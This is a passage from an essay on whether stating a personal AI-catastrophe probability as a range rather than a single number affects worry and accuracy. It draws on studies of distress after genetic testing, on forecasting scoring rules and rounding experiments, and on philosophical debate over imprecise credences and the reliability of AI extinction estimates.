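After twelve months, people who had learned that their risk was higher were less depressed and had greater well-being than people whose risk hadn't changed, even though the first group now had good reason to expect a terrible illness. This fits the shock experiment. When someone's risk goes from 50% to, say, 95%, their prospects are much worse, but their uncertainty, p × (1 − p), falls from 0.25 to about 0.05.

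The result is less clear because nobody assigned people to these groups at random, so those whose risk didn't change may have differed from the others in ways that affected their mood. The differences at twelve months also only just reached significance. Everyone received counselling, and people who volunteer for such a test probably expect to cope with the answer. Pena writes in *Genetic Testing for Huntington's Declined Due to Lack of Effective Treatments* that most people at risk decline the test, partly because they couldn't unlearn a bad result.

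Research on more recent testing is less encouraging. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* followed 98 people who took tests for Huntington's or one of two other inherited brain diseases. Carriers and non-carriers were about equally distressed at the first follow-up, but carriers were more distressed at the second. By then the carriers' median distress score was 0.35, close to the 0.32 measured before the test, while the non-carriers' had fallen from 0.28 to 0.19. So the bad news doesn't seem to have left most carriers much more distressed than before, but they didn't get the relief that non-carriers did.

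Some people may therefore cope better with settled bad news than with an open question, as the colostomy patients did. But this is no reason to prefer "20%" to "5% to 40%", because neither settles whether a catastrophe will happen. However Ines writes her estimate, she is in the same position as the people whose risk didn't change, and nobody can offer her a test. Only a figure close to 0% or 100% would feel like an answer. This may be partly why extreme estimates appeal to people who are tired of wondering, but it doesn't make those estimates more likely to be right.

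The Huntington's studies also measured general distress and mood, but a person can be less depressed after a year and still think about the disease every day.

### When the number is what comes back

If open questions feed repetitive thought, a fixed p(doom) can add to it by raising the question of whether the figure is still right. The PTQ item "I keep asking myself questions without finding an answer" describes this well. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often check things repeatedly, and its symptoms are linked to intolerance of uncertainty, which suggests that some people might recheck a number because they find uncertainty hard to tolerate. This is an inference from correlations, and there seems to be no direct evidence about people who keep returning to a probability.

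First-person accounts are suggestive at best. A week after Evan Hubinger's post, the journalist Amanda Shendruk published an essay in the newsletter *Not-Ship*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that p(doom) is not a statistic, because nobody has measured or calculated anything. It is "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk remembers this whenever a new wave of AI doom news arrives, and adds: "And it helps." (The essay also misquotes Hubinger's horizon, turning "within the next decade" into "by 2030", which makes the claim she is rejecting more alarming than it was.)

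Shendruk's relief comes from rejecting the number rather than widening it. Someone who changes "20%" to "5% to 40%" still thinks the risk has a probability worth estimating and might be as high as 40%. Shendruk thinks nobody's figure is informative, so there is nothing to check and no upper end to fear. It is also easier to reject a stranger's number than one's own. To get the same relief, Ines would have to decide that her own reasoning about AI was worthless.

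Rejecting the number might not ease worry for long, either. If p(doom) figures are meaningless, so are the reassuring ones, and a reader who notices this is left with a danger of unknown size. Shendruk seems to need repeated reminders that the figures are meaningless, since the essay describes this as something to remember "every time" such a claim appears. A person may keep returning to the worry because of the number, but the headlines could equally be the cause.

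Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, describes dread that doesn't depend on a number. The title quotes a political scientist friend of Torres answering "how are you?" in about 2017, who wasn't talking about AI or any probability. Torres uses "existential mood" for a public mood that depends on how people answer certain questions, such as whether extinction is possible, how likely it is, whether the risk is growing and whether it could come soon. Only one of these is about the size of the probability. In the nineteenth century, physicists realised that the second law of thermodynamics would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and some writers despaired over this certain but extremely remote end.

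Shendruk and Torres both write critically about AI for a living. Neither describes having a personal p(doom) and thinking about it more or less often after restating it. Their essays show that a number can bother someone and that someone can feel dread without one, but not how common either experience is.

### The trial nobody seems to have run

A direct test would change how people state the probability of an event they fear, then measure their repetitive thinking over days or weeks. A PubMed search for experiments that manipulate intolerance of uncertainty found no such trial, but the search was narrow and could easily have missed one filed under risk communication, health anxiety or forecasting.

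The closest design is in *Intolerance of Uncertainty* (Mosca, Lauriola and Carleton, 2016). In two studies, with 43 and 169 students, each participant named a bad event that might happen in their own future and went through its possible consequences. They then read statements meant to raise or lower their intolerance of uncertainty. The statements temporarily changed how well people tolerated uncertainty. The researchers also measured worry before and after. Like Ines, these students were thinking about a fear of their own. But the statements changed their attitude to not knowing without changing any probability, and the researchers sought a temporary effect rather than one lasting weeks.

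A trial on p(doom) could recruit people who already have a figure and often think about it. Researchers could randomly assign them to keep the single number or replace it with a range, a range with a best guess, or a conditional estimate. All groups should spend equal time reconsidering their estimates, since reconsidering might itself have an effect. Participants could fill in the PTQ about their thoughts on AI over the previous two weeks, at the start and again after a month or two. Prompting them eight times a day would give more detail, but asking that often whether they are thinking about AI would make some of them think about it.

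The COVID-19 messages changed worry by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is less than 3 points out of 60 on the PTQ. The trial would need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. In Ehring and colleagues' sample, scores taken four weeks apart correlated at .69, so adjusting for each person's starting score would reduce the number needed to about 205 per group.

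### Who might gain or lose

Without such a trial, the best guess is that a range helps some people and bothers others, depending on what their repetitive thoughts are about.

People who keep rechecking their number are the most likely to gain from stating a range instead, because most news won't move their estimate outside a wide range. The benefit should be greatest for people who already thought in ranges.

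People with high intolerance of uncertainty are the most likely to be worse off, at least at first, when given a range instead of a single figure. A range reopens the question for someone who had used a single figure to settle it ("it's 20%, and I've made my plans").

The same people might benefit over a longer period. Therapies for intolerance of uncertainty help people leave questions open, and writing down a range and not revisiting it for a month could be a small exercise of that kind. Worry might rise in the first week and fall later, so a trial that stopped after a few days could be misleading. This is speculative, and an exercise that a therapist sets and reviews may not work when an anxious person tries it alone.

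For people whose dread comes from picturing the outcome, a range will probably make no noticeable difference.

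## What accuracy means for each form

The advice to restate a p(doom) also implies that the new statement will be as accurate as the old one. A single outcome can't show whether it is. If Ines says 20% and the event happens, she can point out that events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

People often treat a forecast as a mistake when an event it called unlikely happens, even though unlikely events sometimes do. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to read about a volcanologist who described the chance of lava travelling 3.5 km as "unlikely", as 20%, or as both. The readers then learned that the lava had gone further. Their ratings of the volcanologist's trustworthiness and expertise fell in every group, most when the forecast was only a word and least when it was only a number. In later experiments, ranges such as "10–30%" protected the forecaster's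 ratings about as well as single numbers did. These ratings measure reputation. Measuring accuracy requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. When they give a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. But calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

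The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't.

Suppose someone believes the probability is p but states q. The score they should expect is:

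p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no choice of words can reduce. It is the same quantity that tracked people's stress in the shock experiment. The second term is the penalty for stating something other than one's belief, and it disappears only when q equals p. So a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they believe.

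Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good. If he took it to mean 50%, the misunderstanding added an expected penalty of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. That raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, the same score a person would get by saying "50%" about everything.

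The same formula gives a tiny penalty for errors about small risks. Someone who believes 0.1% and says 1% has exaggerated the risk tenfold, but the penalty is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The logarithmic score gives such errors much more weight. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so ratios between probabilities matter more than differences. If a catastrophe happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores 6.9 and a forecast of 1% scores 4.6. The Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.980.

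| Believed | Stated | Expected extra penalty, Brier | Expected extra penalty, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.082 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for the error in the first row is about 500 times the penalty for the one in the second row, but under the logarithmic score it is only 12 times as large. The logarithmic score also penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

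Neither score is right for every purpose. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance that everyone dies means eight million expected deaths, and a 1% chance means eighty million. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care about that difference, but the two forecasts would get nearly the same Brier score.

### What rounding costs

Scores like these let researchers test whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry any information. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into two, three or seven equal bins, rounded every forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores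 became. With three bins, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| Three bins | 12% (7%) | 6% (4%) | 236% (55%) |
| Two bins | 31% (22%) | 15% (10%) | 562% (142%) |

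The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good. If one of them gives a 3% chance to something that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0009. Rounding to two bins turns the 3% into 25% and the score into 0.0625, which is about 70 times worse but still respectable. A few questions like that can raise the average loss, so the medians are a better guide.

Seven bins correspond roughly to the seven phrases that US intelligence agencies use, from "remote" to "almost certain". The agencies' official scale has narrower bins at the ends, and rounding to it reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7% for forecasters and 6.1% for superforecasters. Replacing a number with one of seven well-defined phrases might therefore lose very little accuracy. However, readers don't agree on what the phrases mean, and that probably reduces accuracy much more than the rounding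 does.

The results for small probabilities are the most relevant to p(doom). Rounding forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that bin improved the median score by 0.5% on the Brier score and 7.5% on the logarithmic score, apparently because many forecasters had been too sure that things wouldn't happen. Superforecasters, however, lost 32% of their accuracy at the median from the same rounding. Some people can therefore tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk, while for others the distinction adds nothing or makes their forecasts less accurate, and nobody knows which group an AI researcher with a p(doom) of 2% belongs to.

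The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average, and Friedman and colleagues caution that their data can't describe forecasts over several years. Precision might be less useful over longer periods, because there is more time for unforeseen events.

### Being right and being informative

Rounding a forecast makes it vaguer, and in other settings vaguer estimates are more likely to be right. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "Inflation will be between 2% and 20%" is more likely to be right than "between 4% and 6%", but it is too vague to be of much use.

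In one study, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: 140 to 150, and 50 to 300. The researchers told them the correct answer was 159, which only the wide range included, but 90% still preferred the narrow one.

People who give estimates seem to respond to that preference. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. The ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical person would have had to make theirs 17 times as wide. If Ines means "5% to 40%" as a range she is 90% sure of, it is probably too narrow as well.

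But Yaniv and Foster studied ranges for quantities that can be looked up, such as how many members the UN had. A range of 5% to 40% for the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be checked that way, because nobody can look up the true probability.

Researchers can check probability ranges only across a set of forecasts. One test in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) adds up the lower figures and the upper figures separately, then counts how many of the events happened. The forecasts pass if the count falls between the two sums. For ten separate events that each have a range of 5% to 40%, the sums are 0.5 and 4, so the forecaster passes if between one and four of them happen. For a single event, "5% to 40%" always fails, because the count must be 0 or 1 and neither falls between 0.05 and 0.4. Someone who answers "0% to 100%" every time always passes without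 giving any information, so a test of ranges also needs to reward informative forecasts.

### What a range adds to a best guess

A range can still be informative about the person who gives it. Suppose someone puts the risk of an event between 10% and 50% and gives equal weight to every value in between. Their credence is the average, 30%. A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $30 to them, the same as to someone who simply says "30%", so the range doesn't change how they would bet on a single event.

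A range shows how far new evidence could move a person's estimate. To simplify, suppose someone thinks the risk is either 10% or 50%, with equal chances, and that a year of research will show which. Their overall estimate today is 30%. A friend also says 30% but expects to learn nothing from the research. Today the two would accept the same bets on the event, but only the first person has a reason to wait for the results before making a decision that is hard to undo, such as changing careers.

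*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) illustrates the same point with two coins. One is fair. The other has an unknown chance of landing heads, somewhere between 5% and 95%. A person who gives equal weight to all those chances has a credence of 50% in heads for both coins. If each coin then lands heads once, the credence for the fair coin stays at 50%, while the credence for the other rises to 63.5%. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence wouldn't change it much.

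The forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends giving a precise estimate and saying how far it could move. Someone who guesses that there is a 12% chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan this year would keep the 12%, rather than round it to "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid sounding overconfident. Ines might write, "20%, but a month of study could easily take me to 10% or 35%." This keeps her best guess and gives the range a definite meaning, which "5% to 40%" lacks.

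A range reduces accuracy when the person using it forgets the average. If someone whose credence is 30% acts as if the risk were 50%, the expected penalty is 0.04, and it is the same if they act as if the risk were 10%. Alternating between the two doesn't help. Someone who feels the risk is 50% at night and 10% in the morning averages 30%, but the expected penalty is still 0.04 each time.

These penalties correspond to bad decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $20 and would save $100 if the event happened. At 30% it is worth buying, because the expected saving is $30. Someone who hopes for the best and looks only at the 10% expects to save $10, turns it down and is $10 worse off on average. If the precaution costs $40, it is not worth buying, but someone who fears the worst and looks only at the 50% buys it and also loses $10 on average.

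This is another reason to write the best guess beside the range. If Ines writes only "5% to 40%" and a friend takes the midpoint, 22.5%, the penalty relative to her best guess of 20% is 0.0006. If the friend remembers only the 40%, the penalty is 0.04.

### Whether a credence can be a range

All of this assumes that Ines has a best guess. She might object that she doesn't, and that any single number would be made up. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can lack a best guess.

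In a passage that Schoenfield quotes, the philosopher James M. Joyce argues that a person who gives the mystery coin a 50% chance of heads is acting as if they had some reason to rule out the other possibilities, when they have none. On this view, a rational person's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each value that the evidence leaves open. Joyce also distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). A hundred tosses of a fair coin and complete ignorance about a coin can both lead to 50%, but the tosses provide far more evidence.

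The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the reply that resilience already captures this difference without ranges. It also points out a problem with using the width of a range to measure the weight of evidence. If one witness says a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says it favours tails, the range should be wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

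Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, accepts that ranges are tempting. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? It seems absurd to answer 54%, and much more natural to say something like "10% to 80%". But Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have a single number, because of what can happen when somebody offers two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other:

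| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone who knows that both bets are coming should take at least one, since taking both guarantees $5 and refusing both brings nothing. People with a single credence always do, because Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%. For someone whose credence is "10% to 80%", though, Bet A looks good at 10% and bad at 80%, and Bet B looks bad at 10% and good at 80%. It seems reasonable for them to refuse each bet, but they then miss out on a guaranteed $5.

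They could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint, 45%. Elga replies that if no exact number is justified as a belief, it would be strange for a ticket that pays $100 to be worth exactly $45.

Ines could make a similar mistake in ordinary life. She might put nothing into a pension because the risk could be 40%, then refuse to spend the money on a long trip because the risk could be only 5%. She would have a reason for each decision but end up with neither the pension nor the trip.

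Defenders of ranges have answers. Elga reports that Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, and Elga admits he has no further argument against anyone who finds that acceptable. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value. Taken separately, Bet A's worst-case expected value is −$5 (at 80%) and Bet B's is −$7.50 (at 10%), so someone following the rule would reject both. But someone who looks ahead can see that taking A and then B guarantees $5, and will take them. Their opinion of Bet B then depends on whether they already hold Bet A, which wouldn't happen to a person with a single credence who cared only about the money.

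Elga's argument requires each person to have one number, but it also allows different people to have different numbers. It is therefore compatible with Holden Karnofsky's 10–90%, which describes the opinions he finds defensible.

### Why no ordinary score rewards a range

Another objection to ranges concerns how to score their accuracy. The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that people expect their best score only if they report exactly what they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no strictly proper score exists for ranges. Building on this theorem in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) conclude that Joyce can't consistently hold both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they may be imprecise.

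Schoenfield reaches a similar result with a short proof. Take any measure that scores accuracy from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and suppose that a range for the mystery coin scores 0.7 if the coin lands heads. As a single credence in heads rises from 0% to 100%, its score for heads moves smoothly from 0 to 1, so some credence, c, must also score 0.7. If the range and c had different scores for tails, one would be less accurate for tails and only equally accurate for heads, so nobody who cared about accuracy would have a reason to choose it. Schoenfield assumes that a good measure never gives a coherent belief scores that rule it out in this way. The two scores for tails must therefore also be equal, which makes c exactly as accurate as the range however the coin lands.

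The proof shows that a person who cares only about accuracy never needs a range, though it doesn't show that ranges are less accurate. Any duty to use a range must therefore come from something else, such as respect for the evidence. Someone who finds that duty compelling can reject the idea that only accuracy matters. Others, including the philosopher Jason Konek, have proposed scores that depend on how cautious a person wants to be.

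*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes a newer way to score ranges. It first confirms that an ordinary score can't reward honest ranges, because the only such score that never encourages dishonesty gives every forecast the same mark. In the proposed method, the person who will use the forecast tells the forecaster which rules they might use to turn the range into a decision, such as different ways of weighting its two ends, and how likely they are to use each one. The user picks a rule at random only after receiving the range, and the forecaster's reward depends on how well the decision turns out. Since any of the rules could be picked, the forecaster does best in expectation by reporting both ends honestly.

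That method needs somebody to observe the outcome and pay the reward, so it doesn't work for extinction. If Ines gives a best guess with her range, the guess has an ordinary expected score, and the range doesn't lower it. If she gives only the range, "no less accurate than before" has no agreed meaning.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Conditional estimates have a different problem, which is that they can't be checked if the condition isn't met. Ines thinks there is a 30% risk of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence without oversight. If governments make them accept oversight, nobody will ever find out whether 30% was a good estimate. A bet on it would normally be called off and the stakes returned, so she would have lost nothing by saying 90%.

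The mistake would still matter, because it would affect her overall estimate and what she campaigned for. Using 90% instead of 30% for the conditional figure would raise that estimate from 20% to 56%. A forecaster who wants to avoid being proved wrong can also choose conditions that will probably never hold, such as "if a company builds superintelligence next year with no safety testing at all".

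Some parts of a conditional estimate are easier to check. Ines's 60% chance of development without oversight will eventually be scored, and so will forecasts of dated warning signs, like the 2030 events in the conditional trees. If she does badly on those, she has reason to trust her 30% less.

Unconditional forecasts of extinction can be scored too, but only if people survive. Suppose nothing terrible has happened by 2100. Marek's 60% then earns a Brier score of 0.36, Ines's 20% earns 0.04, and a forecast of 0.01% earns almost zero, the perfect score. If humanity had died out, Marek would have scored best, but nobody would be left to calculate the scores. Any published results will therefore favour the optimists, whether or not they were right.

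Researchers have tried to get around this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, acknowledge that it has worked as well as traditional scoring in some settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for AI extinction. There is little evidence to find, however hard forecasters work, and the published medians from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament give them an obvious number to copy.

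### Whether there is any accuracy to lose

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so the estimates are, in their words, "feelings dressed up as numbers". The estimates also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

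A forecaster who lacks data or theory can't use a good track record to show that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate, because someone can have an excellent record on elections and wars and still overestimate such risks ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes 1%. The first is clearly better, but being 95% sure of seeing this in their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. It takes so many for the same reason that the penalty for saying 1% instead of 0.1% was so small.

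They also claim that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has an incentive to report the higher end, because the logarithmic score punishes underestimates so severely. In a footnote, they explain more carefully that a proper score rewards people for reporting the average of their range, which can be far above the middle value. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 50% has an average of 10.8%, though they think the risk is probably 1%. Reporting 10.8% is correct for betting, but a listener could easily misunderstand what this person thinks.

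If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Ines would lose little accuracy about the risk by replacing her 20% with a range, because the 20% was never a reliable estimate of it. The number did reliably show what she believed, though, and a vague statement would lose that information. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events, and they don't object to personal estimates like hers. They object only when governments restrict people's freedom based on numbers nobody can justify.

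They also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are drawn to the field. But as a reader commented under the essay, uncertainty also means nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) had already defended rough probabilities, in response to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that people who manage risks often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and have to use them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Nobody had run large trials that could settle the question, but NASA still had to decide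 whether to launch.

Price's title refers to the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. Price bases a rough idea of acceptable risk to humanity on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is loose, since a flight lasts hours and people may be building advanced AI for the rest of the century. But if the threshold is anywhere near that low, it hardly matters whether p(doom) is 2% or 20%, because both are far above it.

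One objection is that such a low threshold would let anyone block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This is the weakest part of the argument as an answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they refuse to trust those probabilities. Price would have to show that the experts' judgement deserves some weight even without a track record.

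The two sides agree more about how to handle uncertainty than about AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile across a range of possible risks, and Price wants decisions that don't wait for exact figures. Neither approach requires Ines to choose between 20% and 25%. But how much to give up for safety does depend on whether the risk is nearer 10% or 0.01%, and the two sides still disagree about that.

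### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very low and very high estimates have a further weakness. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a scientific report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall risk also has to account for the possibility that the argument is flawed.

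Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. Together these add a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, which is a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. One in a thousand is also a low estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

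The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. With doubts that small, an estimate of 10% might become 10.001%. But arguments about superintelligence are far less secure than calculations in physics. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that their main argument about AI is flawed, and that the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if it were:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
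|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 95% | 70% |

The same doubts barely change the middle estimate, but they multiply the lowest by 300 and lower the highest by 25 percentage points. So someone who gives a figure near 0% or 100% needs to be almost certain of both their reasoning and the answer it leads to. Adding a range may not fix this, because a person who widens "95%" to "90% to 99%" by varying the assumptions inside one argument still hasn't allowed for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.
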